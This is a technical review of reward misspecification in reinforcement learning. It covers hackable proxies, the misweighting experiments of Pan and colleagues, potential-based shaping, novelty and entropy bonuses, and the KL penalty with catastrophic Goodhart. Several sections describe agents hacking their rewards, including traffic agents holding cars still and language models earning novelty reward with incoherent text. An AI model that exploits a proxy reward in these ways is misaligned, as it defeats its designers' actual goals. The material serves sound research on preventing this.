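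Designers also break the fourth premise whenever they revise a reward, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this can help. They prove that regular updates guarantee improvement if the proxy always contains the attributes with the highest current sensitivity, the system changes the world slowly enough between updates, and it wastes nothing. Without the last assumption, the safest choice in the worst case is to switch the system off immediately, because it might destroy a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy. Another solution is to hold every omitted attribute constant, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. They admit that this is difficult for attributes nobody has listed.

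### Proxies that are safe at any pressure

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) looked for proxies whose improvement would never lead to a worse policy under the true reward. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the expected proxy return while lowering the expected true return. When every stochastic policy is available, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank all policies identically or one gives every policy the same return.

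Expected returns are linear in the occupancy measure, so if the returns for two rewards increase in different directions and the occupancy measure can move in every direction, some small step raises one return and lowers the other.

By this standard, almost any error in a weight makes a reward hackable. If the designer sets w to 0.6 instead of 0.5, the brief style is still best. But a mixture that is brief three quarters of the time and guesses the rest of the time scores higher than the careful style on the proxy (0.895 against 0.86) and lower on the true objective (0.825 against 0.85). Moving from careful to that mixture would be a hack, even though training all the way to the optimum would produce the right policy.

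If only the three pure styles are available, however, any weight between 0.4 and about 0.78 ranks them in the correct order: brief, careful, guess. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, for any true reward and any finite set of policies that don't all behave alike, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. In their example, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives each room 1 point is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning only the kitchen, by 2 points to 1, although their true values are 2.5 and 3.

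The impossibility result holds even if we consider only policies that are close to the best on the proxy, or only policies that are nearly deterministic. Skalse and colleagues conclude that rewards learned from data are almost certainly hackable, and recommend treating them as a way to train a policy that people then check before deployment. But their definition covers every possible pair of policies, while a training run passes through only one sequence of them. They describe the definition as "arguably too strict" and say that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking.

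*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition closer to what a designer would worry about. A proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy is hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse on the true reward than the reference policy. A weight of 0.6 passes this test, but a weight of 1.5 fails because training takes the model from 0.85 to 0.60. The run with w = 0.3 from an even mixture passes because it rises from 0.78 to 0.85 overall, even though it loses some of its earlier gains. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts the same definition and gives conditions under which its repaired reward can't be hackable. This weaker standard can therefore be met, at least in theory, while the original one almost never can.

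### Misweighting in trained agents

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) provides early experimental evidence from nine faulty proxies in four environments: traffic control, policy in a simulated COVID-19 epidemic, blood-glucose management and an Atari game. Some proxies had the right terms with the wrong relative weights (misweighting). Others replaced a quantity with a different one meant to capture the same idea (ontological errors), and others measured the right quantity over too small an area (errors of scope). The researchers then made the agents more capable by enlarging their networks, training them for longer, giving them finer control over their actions or reducing the noise in their observations.

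More capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward. This happened with five of the nine proxies as the networks grew, and with four of them the true reward fell abruptly at a certain size. In the traffic environment, one proxy rewarded high average speed instead of short journeys. Larger networks learned to hold some cars still so that the rest could drive faster, which raised the average speed but lengthened the average journey.

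Greater capability, unlike extra pressure alone, expands the set of policies a network can learn. A faulty reward may therefore look harmless until a model is large enough to learn the strategy that exploits it. The designer with w = 1.5 would see only improvement from a model that had never learned to guess.

Larger networks led to worse outcomes for only one of the four misweighted proxies, compared with four of the other five. The misweighted Atari proxy did cause harm when training went on for longer. Nine handwritten proxies are too few to establish how dangerous each kind of error is, but the pattern fits the geometry, in which a range of wrong weights can have the same optimum as the correct ones.

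### When maximising one candidate is right

Armstrong (2019), in *When Goodharting is optimal*, argues that it can be right to maximise one possible objective and ignore the others completely. In his example, a robot can stand on a left, middle or right square. Its designers want it to earn one point per turn either for standing on the left or for standing on the right, and the robot assigns these possibilities probabilities of 50.1% and 49.9%. Even with odds this close, its best policy is to go left and stay there forever, because alternating would waste turns on the middle square. A supporter of either objective would accept the policy of staying on the more probable side before knowing which side that would be.

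The same argument applies to weights. Suppose a designer thinks the true weight on brevity is equally likely to be 0.5 or 2.5. The expected objective is then correctness + 1.5 × brevity, and the guess maximises it, with an expected value of 1.60 compared with 1.50 for brief. If the true weight turns out to be 0.5, the result looks like the Goodhart failure at the start of this section. The guess was still the right choice given what the designer knew, as long as both possible objectives are linear and measured in the same units.

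The last condition matters because the scores of the three styles span only 0.30 points if the weight is 0.5 but 1.55 points if it is 2.5, so the second possibility dominates the average. If each objective is rescaled to run from 0 for its worst style to 1 for its best, the brief style averages 0.84 and the guess only 0.50. Armstrong recommends this kind of normalisation but notes that all the standard methods introduce small distortions.

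Diminishing returns are a more serious problem for the argument. Armstrong changes the robot's reward so that each further turn on a square is worth slightly less, in proportion to 1 ÷ (log n + 1) after n turns there. Even with this very mild decline, the best policy keeps returning to both squares forever, as long as neither probability is zero. He thinks people fear Goodhart failures partly because their real preferences also have diminishing returns, so that a world with twice as much friendship and no fun is worse than one with both.

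The same thing can happen when the weight is exactly right. Suppose every answer in a style has that style's average brevity, and the true objective is correctness + 1.5 × √brevity, so that shortening a long answer is worth more than shortening one that is already short. The careful style is then worth 1.27, the brief style 1.76 and the guess 1.60. A linear reward with the same weight of 1.5 selects the guess rather than the brief style. The error is that the reward's brevity term is linear, so checking the weight would not reveal it.

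Armstrong adds two conditions. The designer should maximise the probability-weighted average of the candidate objectives rather than only the most likely one, and the true objective must be among the candidates and not have an unfairly low probability. He considers the second condition the hardest to ensure, since simple proxies usually leave out something important and complicated objectives tend to look improbable. His conclusion also depends on the shape of the Pareto front. If the front is well rounded, a compromise gives every candidate objective a good share and small errors do little harm, but if it is flat, a small error can send the policy to one extreme.

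Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that the analysis assumes nobody can learn more about the true reward. When they can, he wrote, settling on the most likely candidate or the average one is almost always worse than learning more, and Armstrong agreed. A designer unsure whether to use a weight of 0.5 or 2.5 could show users some brief answers and some guesses before training a model to produce either.

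## Which auxiliary rewards change what is learned

Some auxiliary rewards describe behaviour the designer wants, such as shorter answers. Others, such as an exploration bonus, are there only to help training. With a reward of the second kind, the best policy for the summed reward should also be the best policy for the task reward. When this holds, a badly chosen weight may slow training but can't make a worse policy optimal. Otherwise, the auxiliary reward competes with the task reward and can cause the same Goodhart failures as any other misweighted term.

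### Paying for progress

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They first rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it earned the reward on part of each circle and lost nothing on the rest.

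Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives a small example of an auxiliary reward that changes the best policy. A bicycle moves along a row of four positions towards a goal. Each step loses 1 point, and the last step, into the goal, earns 100. Suppose the designer adds 3 points for each step towards the goal except the last. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so a loop of one step forward and one step back earns 1 point. Without discounting, every extra loop raises the total, and the best policy puts off reaching the goal for as long as possible. Subtracting 3 points for each step back fixes this, because a loop then loses 2 points, as it did before the designer added the bonus.

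Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave the general rule, which goes by the name of potential-based shaping. The designer assigns each situation s a number Φ(s), its potential, which estimates how promising it is. Moving from s to s′ then earns the bonus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. In the bicycle example γ is 1 and the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. Over three steps, from s₀ to s₃, the discounted bonuses add up to

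[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The sum telescopes because each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once. If the run ends at s₃ and the final potential is zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This term depends only on where the agent started, so it shifts every policy's return by the same constant and doesn't change their ranking. As Klassen points out, the best policy remains optimal and near-optimal policies remain near-optimal.

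Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Without further knowledge of the environment, any other bonus for moving between situations may make a worse policy optimal, unless it only rescales the whole reward. A bonus of a different form might still be harmless in a particular task, but this is not guaranteed in general.

A potential still affects how fast the agent learns. The ideal potential would be the return that the best policy could get from each situation, and designers try to approximate it. Klassen describes a test on a grid where the agent loses 1 point per step and a move succeeds 80% of the time, and otherwise goes in a random direction. The potential was minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, a rough estimate of the remaining return. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, shows why such a potential can't change the goal. Many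 algorithms keep a running estimate of the return from each action. An agent that starts with the potentials added to its initial estimates makes the same updates as one that receives the shaping bonus. Shaping is therefore equivalent to changing the initial estimates, which further training corrects if they are wrong.

### When the guarantee fails

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates the conditions for this cancellation, which depend on whether runs end. If runs never end, the discount factor must be below 1 and the potential must be bounded, so that the leftover term shrinks to zero. If runs end, the usual solution is to set the potential of every final situation to zero.

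Time limits often break this condition. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) explains that researchers commonly divide training into fixed-length episodes, which can end in a state with any potential. The leftover γⁿΦ(sₙ) then rewards the agent for being in a high-potential state when time runs out. Setting the final potential to zero restores the guarantee. But if the task rewards only reaching the goal, every failed attempt from the same start then has the same return, however close it came. The paper's method deliberately keeps the final potentials and gives up the guarantee.

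The same limitation applies to a language model trained with GRPO on one total score per answer. With a final potential of zero and no discounting, potential-based shaping adds −Φ(prompt) to the score of every answer in the group. The group mean shifts by the same amount, so the advantages don't change. This shaping can help only an algorithm that assigns credit within an answer.

The potential must also stay fixed, or at least each step must subtract exactly what the previous step added. Suppose a designer raises the potential of one position from 3 to 5 while the agent is standing on it. With no discounting, the agent gained 3 points on entering and loses 5 on leaving, a net loss of 2 points, so another route may look better.

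With discounting, potential-based shaping can give an agent positive reward at every step of a loop. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* warns that it is then too strong to say, as people sometimes do, that loops earn nothing. If every non-final situation has a potential of −10 and γ is 0.9, each step of a loop adds −9 + 10 = 1 point. The discounted total of an endless loop is 10 points, but an agent that goes straight to a final situation with zero potential gets the same 10 points at once, so looping gives no advantage.

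### Novelty bonuses

Shaping requires a designer who knows roughly what progress toward the goal looks like. When nobody does, a common substitute is a novelty bonus (also called curiosity or intrinsic reward), which rewards the agent for finding something new. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, random play hardly ever scores, so the task reward gives the algorithm almost nothing to reinforce. A novelty bonus encourages the agent to reach new places, some of which contain points. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, write the total reward as task reward + λ × novelty. They measure novelty mainly with random network distillation (RND), which trains one network to predict the output of another network with fixed random parameters. The prediction error is high for unfamiliar images and falls as they become familiar.

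Such a bonus can change the long-run optimum only if it doesn't fade. Suppose an agent chooses in each episode between a task worth 0.5 points and a side room that gives a novelty bonus of 1 ÷ √n points on the nth visit. From the fifth visit onwards, the room gives less than the task, so in the long run only the task is worth doing. If the room instead gave 0.8 points every time, the agent would always prefer it.

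The standard example of a bonus that persists is the noisy television. Suppose an agent earns a bonus whenever it fails to predict what it will see next, and its maze contains a screen showing random pictures. The agent can never learn to predict the next picture, so it can keep collecting the bonus by sitting in front of the screen. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) warns that a secondary reward can change which policies are optimal, citing a 2018 study of curiosity by Burda, Edwards, Pathak and others.

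Chen and colleagues built a small version of this trap. Their agent earns 1 point for each moment it spends at a spot at the top of a map. A corridor at the bottom contains dots that move to new random places at the start of every episode, so they never become fully familiar. The corridor distracted the agent with the RND bonus, which scored worse on average over five runs than an agent trained on the task reward alone.

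Even when a bonus fades, an agent may settle into a poor habit before it has gone. Designers often reduce λ on a fixed schedule to be safe, but the right schedule varies between tasks. In the game *Carnival*, Chen and colleagues' method gave novelty more influence near the end of training, and the score jumped at the same time.

That method, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), adds a condition: the agent may pursue novelty only if it still earns as much task reward as the best policy for the task alone. This would leave the maximum task reward untouched and use novelty only to choose among the policies that reach it. Nobody knows that maximum in advance, so EIPO estimates it by training a second policy on the task reward alone. The policy that explores maximises

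(1 + m) × task reward + novelty

where m is a Lagrange multiplier, a weight that training adjusts to enforce the condition. When the exploring policy earns less task reward than the second policy, m rises. When it earns more, m falls. In the side-room example with a permanent bonus of 0.8, m would have to exceed 0.6 before the task became the better choice. The two policies take turns collecting data and learn from each other's runs, which works only while they behave similarly. In the corridor experiment, m fell for about the first half-million steps, levelled off as the agent found the task reward, and rose after about a million steps.

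The main test covered 61 Atari games, with at least five runs per game for each method. Chen and colleagues report the probability that a run with one method outscores a run with another, where 0.5 means no difference. RND scored 0.49 (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.52) against the same algorithm, PPO, without any bonus. Its gains in some games and losses in others roughly cancelled. EIPO scored 0.65 (0.62 to 0.67) against PPO without a bonus, and 0.59 against a version of RND whose bonus shrank on a schedule. The researchers also tuned λ separately for each of a few games, and no setting of RND helped consistently.

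EIPO also did well on the hard games, where RND had beaten the task reward alone. Its average score there was slightly above that of the best RND version, though the confidence intervals were very wide and overlapped. These results support the idea that the weight on an auxiliary reward should depend on the task reward. However, the measure counts only how often a method wins, not by how much, and the gains were less consistent in preliminary tests with a different novelty measure.

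Another approach is to make the novelty bonus cancel out. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) extends the shaping theorem to bonuses that come from trained networks. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), the earlier paper's method for converting the bonus in effect subtracts all the accumulated novelty reward at the last step of an episode. With no discounting, an agent that collected 3, 2 and 1 points would lose 6 at the end. The proof requires that the bonus at each step does not depend on the agent's future actions. In two small test environments, a grid with a locked door and a walk along a cliff, the conversion kept the agent from settling on a suboptimal policy and could speed up training.

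### Exploration bonuses for language models

A language model has no map to explore, so researchers must decide what counts as new. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) surveys their attempts. Some methods reward individual tokens that were hard to predict. One of them, CDE, combines how surprising a response is with how much several estimates of its value disagree. Yang and colleagues object that a model can raise its novelty score by writing incoherent text. Such text is hard to predict, so it can earn a reward for the same reason the noisy television does.

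Other methods score the whole line of reasoning. MERCI estimates how often the model has produced similar reasoning before and penalises repetition. The i-MENTOR method gives its bonus only to wrong answers, so a correct answer remains the best outcome as long as the bonus is smaller than the reward for correctness. But a model that can't solve every problem can still earn a higher average reward by solving fewer of them. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a novel wrong answer earns 0.5, a model that solves 50% of problems and makes novel mistakes averages 0.75, compared with 0.60 for a model that solves 60% and makes familiar mistakes. The advantage may disappear once those novel mistakes become familiar.

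A few methods base the reward on confidence instead of novelty. DACE penalises certainty on difficult problems and rewards it on easy ones. INTUITOR uses the model's own certainty as its only reward, so a wrong answer earns as much as an equally confident correct one. Yang and colleagues found no study that compares these methods on a shared benchmark. Most of the methods use fixed weights, which may not carry over to other tasks, and the Atari results are a reason to doubt that one weight will suit every task.

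### The KL penalty as an auxiliary reward

The KL penalty moves the optimum even when the rest of the reward is correct. For the mostly careful starting model from the previous section, with the correct weight on brevity and β = 0.1, the policy that maximizes the penalized reward is brief only 15% of the time. It scores 0.86 on the true objective, while a model that was always brief would score 0.90.

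Replacing the reference model regularly, as DeepSeek did, weakens this pull. If training converges before each replacement, ten rounds at β = 0.1 lead to the same policy as one round at β = 0.01, and that policy is brief 94% of the time. In the same way, the replacements weaken any protection the penalty offered.

Designers accept the penalty's drawbacks because the reward may be wrong. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) model the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. They find that whether the penalty protects the true objective depends on how common very large errors are.

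A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Wealth is roughly heavy-tailed, so if two people have a combined fortune of 10 billion dollars, one of them probably owns nearly all of it. Height is not heavy-tailed, so if two people have a combined height of four metres, both are probably tall.

Two invented reward models illustrate why this matters. The chance that the error exceeds x is 1/x³ (for x of at least 1) in the heavy-tailed model and e⁻ˣ in the light-tailed one. A policy that makes errors larger than some threshold t happen with probability 1/t, and otherwise behaves like the reference model, raises the average error by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the heavy-tailed case and by about 1 point in the light-tailed case. The table gives the KL divergence this requires.

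| Threshold t | Probability of exceeding t | Divergence, heavy tail | Divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10 | 0.37 nats | 0.67 nats |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.013 nats | 0.99 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.00003 nats | 1.00 nats |

When errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, the policy can gain the same reward with almost no divergence from the reference model by making its exploits rarer and more extreme. This doesn't work when the errors are light-tailed, because huge errors are then so improbable under the reference model that the divergence needed never becomes small.

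Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model and has a finite average, then for any target reward and any divergence above zero, some policy reaches the target within that divergence. If the true reward is light-tailed, such a policy is no better than the reference model on the true objective, because it behaves almost identically except in rare cases where the proxy's error is enormous, an outcome they call catastrophic Goodhart. The result applies to language models because a reward model scores only the finished text.

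The positive result has more conditions. The true reward and the error must both be light-tailed and independent of each other, the true reward must have no upper limit, and the proxy must have a continuous distribution. Under these conditions, the best policy's true reward rises without limit as β falls towards zero, so a designer could keep improving the model by relaxing the penalty.

Independence is the condition most likely to fail, and Kwa and colleagues say that it seems not to hold in practice. It also fails for the answering styles. When the weight on brevity is 1.5 instead of 0.5, each style's error equals its average brevity. These errors never exceed 1, so they are light-tailed, but the guess has both the largest error and the lowest true value. This is why training with a weak KL penalty lowered the true objective in the previous section, despite the light tails.

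A heavy tail does not make failure inevitable either. The theorem proves that disastrous policies with low divergence exist, but which policy training finds depends on how training proceeds. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the proxy and the divergence would both grow, in which case the true objective might still improve. They are more worried about systems that adjust β to hold the divergence near a target. They argue that once the proxy is very high, a policy can gain more by making its rare exploits more extreme and letting its ordinary answers get worse.

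The researchers also scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each of two real reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They used Starling to score another 16,000 sequences written by the chat model Llama 7B. The smaller model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on Llama's text were both close to a normal distribution, which is light-tailed. It was unclear whether Starling's scores on random tokens were light-tailed. Sampling rarely reaches the extremes, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling would score very highly. If Llama produced the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time, its average reward would rise by only about 0.02 points, with a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the original model.

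These measurements make catastrophic Goodhart look unlikely for these two models. But they measure the proxy reward rather than its error, and the search examined a tiny fraction of possible texts. Both reward models are also fairly small, so the results are weak evidence about much larger ones. Earlier research had found that optimizing a learned reward too far lowers the true objective, and Kwa and colleagues suspect this happens because error and quality are dependent. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't account for the success of training on human feedback.

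A bounded reward prevents the catastrophic case, and a correctness score of 0 or 1 is already bounded. But capping the reward can be a mistake when the true objective is itself heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no incentive to limit a very large loss beyond the point where the designer had capped it.

### Length, format and entropy

Yang and colleagues classify length and format rewards as reward shaping, which they say guides a model without substantially altering the optimal policy. Neither reward is potential-based when it depends on the finished answer, so the policy invariance theorem doesn't cover them. Yang and colleagues also warn that every extra term gives the policy something new to exploit.

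They can still be harmless if some policy gets both the highest possible task reward and the highest possible auxiliary score, because adding the auxiliary term then only breaks ties between policies that are equally good at the task. Format rewards such as DeepSeek's often meet this condition. Length rewards meet it less often, though a small enough weight may still leave the most accurate policy with the highest total reward, as it does with the careful style.

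The discount factor can act as a length penalty even though it isn't one of the reward terms. With γ = 0.999 and a single reward at the end, a correct 1,000-token answer is worth 37% as much as a correct one-token answer. According to Yang and colleagues, nearly all language-model training avoids this by setting γ to 1.

An entropy bonus moves the optimum towards random behaviour. It can also reward an agent for never finishing, which *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?* (Yu, Zhang and Xu, 2022) demonstrates on a short chain of positions.

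| Auxiliary term | Does it move the task optimum? | What this depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Potential-based shaping | No | The potential stays fixed and is zero wherever a run ends |
| Novelty bonus that fades | Not in the long run | Training must not settle on a poor policy before the bonus fades |
| Novelty bonus that persists | Yes, if it outweighs the task reward | EIPO raises the weight on the task reward to prevent this |
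| KL penalty | Yes, towards the reference model | The pull weakens with a smaller β or regular replacement of the reference model |
| Length reward | Often | A small weight may leave the best policy unchanged |
| Format reward | Usually not | The best answers must be able to follow the format |
| Entropy bonus | Yes, towards randomness | The pull grows with the entropy coefficient α |

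## The entropy bonus as a rival to the task reward

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning treats randomness as worth having for its own sake. The agent maximises

J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( R(sₜ, aₜ) + α H(π(·|sₜ)) ) ]

where E is the average over rollouts, so each nat of entropy earns α points at every step. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, describe the aim as "to succeed at the task while acting as randomly as possible". This is easy when several actions are equally good. When one action is best, the agent can gain entropy only by sometimes taking a worse one.

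### A single decision

Let Q(a) be the value of action a. Giving a little more probability to a changes the objective at a rate of Q(a) − α ln π(a), apart from a constant. At the optimum this rate must be the same for every action, because otherwise the agent could gain by moving probability from one action to another. It follows that

π(a) = exp(Q(a) ÷ α) ÷ Σ_b exp(Q(b) ÷ α)

where the sum runs over all actions b. The earlier formula for the KL penalty gives the same policy if the reference model picks every action equally often. The table applies the formula to the three answering styles, with the correct weight of 0.5 on brevity.

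| α | Careful | Brief | Guess | Entropy (nats) | True objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 99% | 0% | 0.04 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 37% | 60% | 3% | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 35% | 37% | 28% | 1.09 | 0.80 |

At α = 1, a fully random policy earns an entropy bonus of 1.10 points, while the best style earns only 0.30 points more task reward than the worst. The policy is therefore close to an even mixture of styles.

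For a single decision, the bonus can lower the best policy's task reward by at most α ln 3, because a model that is always brief scores 0.90 with no entropy. The brief style also remains the most probable at every α. A designer can therefore train with the bonus and then remove the randomness by always taking the most probable action. Haarnoja and colleagues did something similar when they evaluated their agents using the average action instead of a random one.

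The best policy depends only on the ratio of the rewards to α, so if every score were ten times as large, α = 1 would produce the policy in the middle row. Without the entropy bonus, increasing all rewards by the same factor wouldn't change the best policy. Haarnoja and colleagues warn that a poor choice of α can badly damage performance.

### Automatic temperature tuning

Haarnoja and colleagues call α the temperature. Their algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), trains a critic and an actor. The critic estimates the value of each action, including the entropy the agent will collect later. The actor is the policy, which training moves towards the exponential formula. The first version of SAC needed a hand-picked α for each task. Choosing α was difficult because the size of the rewards differs between tasks and changes as the policy improves.

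The later version asks the designer for a minimum average entropy, H̄, and maximises the task reward subject to that minimum. The temperature becomes a Lagrange multiplier, which training adjusts by reducing

α × (H(π) − H̄)

α falls when the policy is more random than the target and rises when it is less random. If the target entropy for the answering styles were 0.64 nats, tuning would settle at α = 0.06, where the model is brief 69% of the time and careful 30% of the time, and scores 0.88 on the true objective. If every score were ten times as large, α would settle at 0.6 and the policy would be the same.

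The target applies to the average over all situations, so the policy can be precise in some situations and random in others. On standard simulated control tasks, SAC did about as well with automatic tuning as with an α the researchers had tuned separately for each task.

Automatic tuning solves the problem of scale, but the designer must still set the minimum entropy, which is how much randomness the policy must keep. The policy that earns the most task reward is normally deterministic, so Haarnoja and colleagues expect entropy to fall to that minimum. For continuous actions, such as a steering angle, the minimum is often negative, because the entropy of a uniform choice from a range is the logarithm of the range's width, which is negative for widths below 1. A uniform choice from −1 to 1 has an entropy of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while one from a tenth of that range has an entropy of ln 0.2,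 or −1.61 nats.

*A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026) uses a target entropy of −1.8 to train an underwater robot to follow pipelines, and keeps the entropy weight α from falling below 0.018 so that some entropy bonus always remains. For safety-critical control, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* suggests a more conservative target or a separate safety layer.

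### Why the harm grows over several steps

With several decisions, the entropy available later affects the choices the agent makes now. The soft value of a situation is the most that the agent can expect from it in reward and entropy together:

V(s) = α ln Σₐ exp(Q(s, a) ÷ α)

If ten actions all lead to a reward of r, the soft value is r + α ln 10, but if only one does and the other nine are disastrous, it is just r. With α = 1, the agent therefore values a situation where its choice makes no difference 2.3 points more than one where only one action works, even if both end in the same reward.

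Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025), in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, designed a small problem to illustrate this effect. An agent picks a number between −1 and 1. A negative number takes it to a good state and any other number takes it to a bad state. It then picks again. In the good state, the agent earns 1 point for a number between −0.1 and 0.1 and loses 20 points for any other number. In the bad state, it loses 1 point whatever it picks. The discount factor is 0.99 and α is 1.

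For continuous actions, the sum in the soft value becomes an integral, and the width of a range takes the place of the number of actions:

V(good) = ln(0.2 × e¹ + 1.8 × e⁻²⁰) = −0.61

V(bad) = ln(2 × e⁻¹) = −0.31

Discounted back to the first decision, these become −0.603 and −0.304, so the agent prefers the bad state. It would gain 1 point almost every time in the good state, and it always loses 1 point in the bad one. But the bad state allows a range of actions ten times as wide, which adds 2.3 points of entropy and outweighs the 2-point difference in task reward.

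By the exponential formula, the agent should choose the bad state 57% of the time, but Zhang and colleagues report that their SAC agent ended up in it in almost every run. SAC draws its actions from a bell curve, and in the good state this curve was much narrower than the safe range. The good state therefore offered even less entropy than the formula assumes, and its value at the first decision fell to about −1.70, compared with −0.49 for the bad state. PPO, trained without an entropy bonus, learned to choose the good state.

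More exploration or longer training would not help, because the agent has already found the best policy for the summed reward. Turning off the policy's randomness after training would not help either, because the most probable first action now leads to the bad state.

A smaller α would solve this problem, because the good state has the higher soft value whenever α is below about 0.87. More generally, when a step requires the agent to restrict its actions to a tenth of their range, the lost entropy bonus can offset a task-reward advantage of up to 2.3α. At α = 0.2 that is 0.46 points, but over ten such steps in a row it could reach 4.6 points. Zhang and colleagues argue that difficult control problems often have this structure. A drone or a fast vehicle needs precise actions at a series of critical moments. After a serious mistake, every action is about equally bad, and the agent can act at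 random and collect the entropy bonus until it crashes. Language models choose among a very large number of tokens at every step, and their entropy can explode or collapse during training.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that this trap can be added to any task with continuous actions. They pick a state and insert an intermediate state before each of its possible successors. In the intermediate state, one range of actions leads on as before and another leads to a dead end. The designer can give the intermediate state any soft value by choosing the widths of the two ranges and the reward at the dead end. By their theorem, this construction, called an entropic bifurcation extension, can make the maximum-entropy policy in the chosen state follow any distribution over actions without changing it in the other original states. A suitable reward for continuing leaves the truly optimal policy unchanged.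 With such traps everywhere, the maximum-entropy policy can score as badly as the worst policy for the original task, while the true optimum keeps its score.

The theorem is about tasks built to defeat a particular α. It doesn't show that ordinary tasks contain such traps, or that a single task can defeat every α. When the number of actions is finite, the limit on the damage from a single decision extends to whole rollouts. The policy can't lose more than α times the largest total entropy it could collect, so in any such task the loss disappears as α approaches zero. Zhang and colleagues say their analysis doesn't mean that maximum-entropy methods are unsuitable for control.

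### Where entropy hurt and where it helped

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the effect occurs in more realistic tasks by comparing SAC, with α fixed at 0.2, to PPO without an entropy bonus in six simulated environments. SAC did worse in three of them: a vehicle following a curved track at high speed, a quadrotor following a path, and a four-legged robot. SAC learned well in a simplified version of the quadrotor task, where the agent controlled only overall thrust and pitch, but failed when it had to set the speeds of all four rotors.

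The researchers also trained a second critic on the data SAC had collected, but left entropy out of its value estimates. They compared the two critics at a moment when the vehicle was about to leave the track. SAC's own critic favoured an action that took the vehicle further off course. The second critic gave its highest values to a small range of actions that steered the vehicle back, like the one PPO had learned. SAC's data therefore contained the information needed to correct the vehicle's course, but including entropy in the value estimates obscured it.

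SAC did better than PPO in the other three environments:

- In Obstacle2D, an agent must get round a wall to reach a goal. Moving straight towards the goal earns points at first, and PPO got stuck in front of the wall as its actions became less and less varied. SAC found the way round.
- In Acrobot, a two-part arm must swing itself upright and stay there. Both algorithms managed the swing, but only SAC learned to keep the arm up.
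- In Hopper, a one-legged robot must hop forwards. SAC's critic favoured leaning forward, which the plain critic rated as worse than a more stable pose at that stage of training. The risky lean later led to higher rewards.

The same distortion that ruined the vehicle's steering helped other agents escape poor policies. But SAC and PPO differ in many ways besides entropy. For example, SAC reuses old data, while PPO learns only from recent rollouts. We therefore can't tell from comparing them how much of the difference comes from the bonus.

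A better test changes only the entropy. Zhang and colleagues built a variant called SAC-AdaEnt, which trains both the usual critic and a plain one without the entropy bonus, then compares their values for several sampled actions in each situation. The policy learns from the usual critic unless the values differ too much, in which case it learns from the plain one. The researchers made the same change to soft Q-learning, another maximum-entropy algorithm. The table gives the average returns, where higher is better, and their standard deviations.

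| Algorithm | Vehicle | Quadrotor | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, α = 0.2 | −2,004 ± 868 | −475 ± 245 | 3,484 ± 324 |
| SAC, automatic α | −1,552 ± 637 | −667 ± 233 | 2,572 ± 901 |
| SAC-AdaEnt | −1,250 ± 725 | −248 ± 45 | 3,285 ± 958 |
| Soft Q-learning | −2,715 ± 453 | −6,083 ± 1,632 | 2,998 ± 158 |
| Soft Q-learning with AdaEnt | −2,078 ± 267 | −4,499 ± 864 | 3,116 ± 25 |

The adaptive variants improved average performance in both tasks where the entropy bonus had hurt it, and kept most or all of the performance in Hopper. The improvement is clearest for SAC on the quadrotor and less certain on the vehicle, where results varied widely between runs. Automatic tuning of α helped on the vehicle but not on the quadrotor, and it didn't beat PPO on the difficult tasks. It uses one α for every situation, so it can't remove the bonus only at the critical moments.

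Zhang and colleagues built SAC-AdaEnt to test their explanation, not as a practical algorithm. Checking whether the two critics disagree requires a good estimate of how their values vary over all the actions in a situation, which they consider unrealistic when actions have many dimensions.

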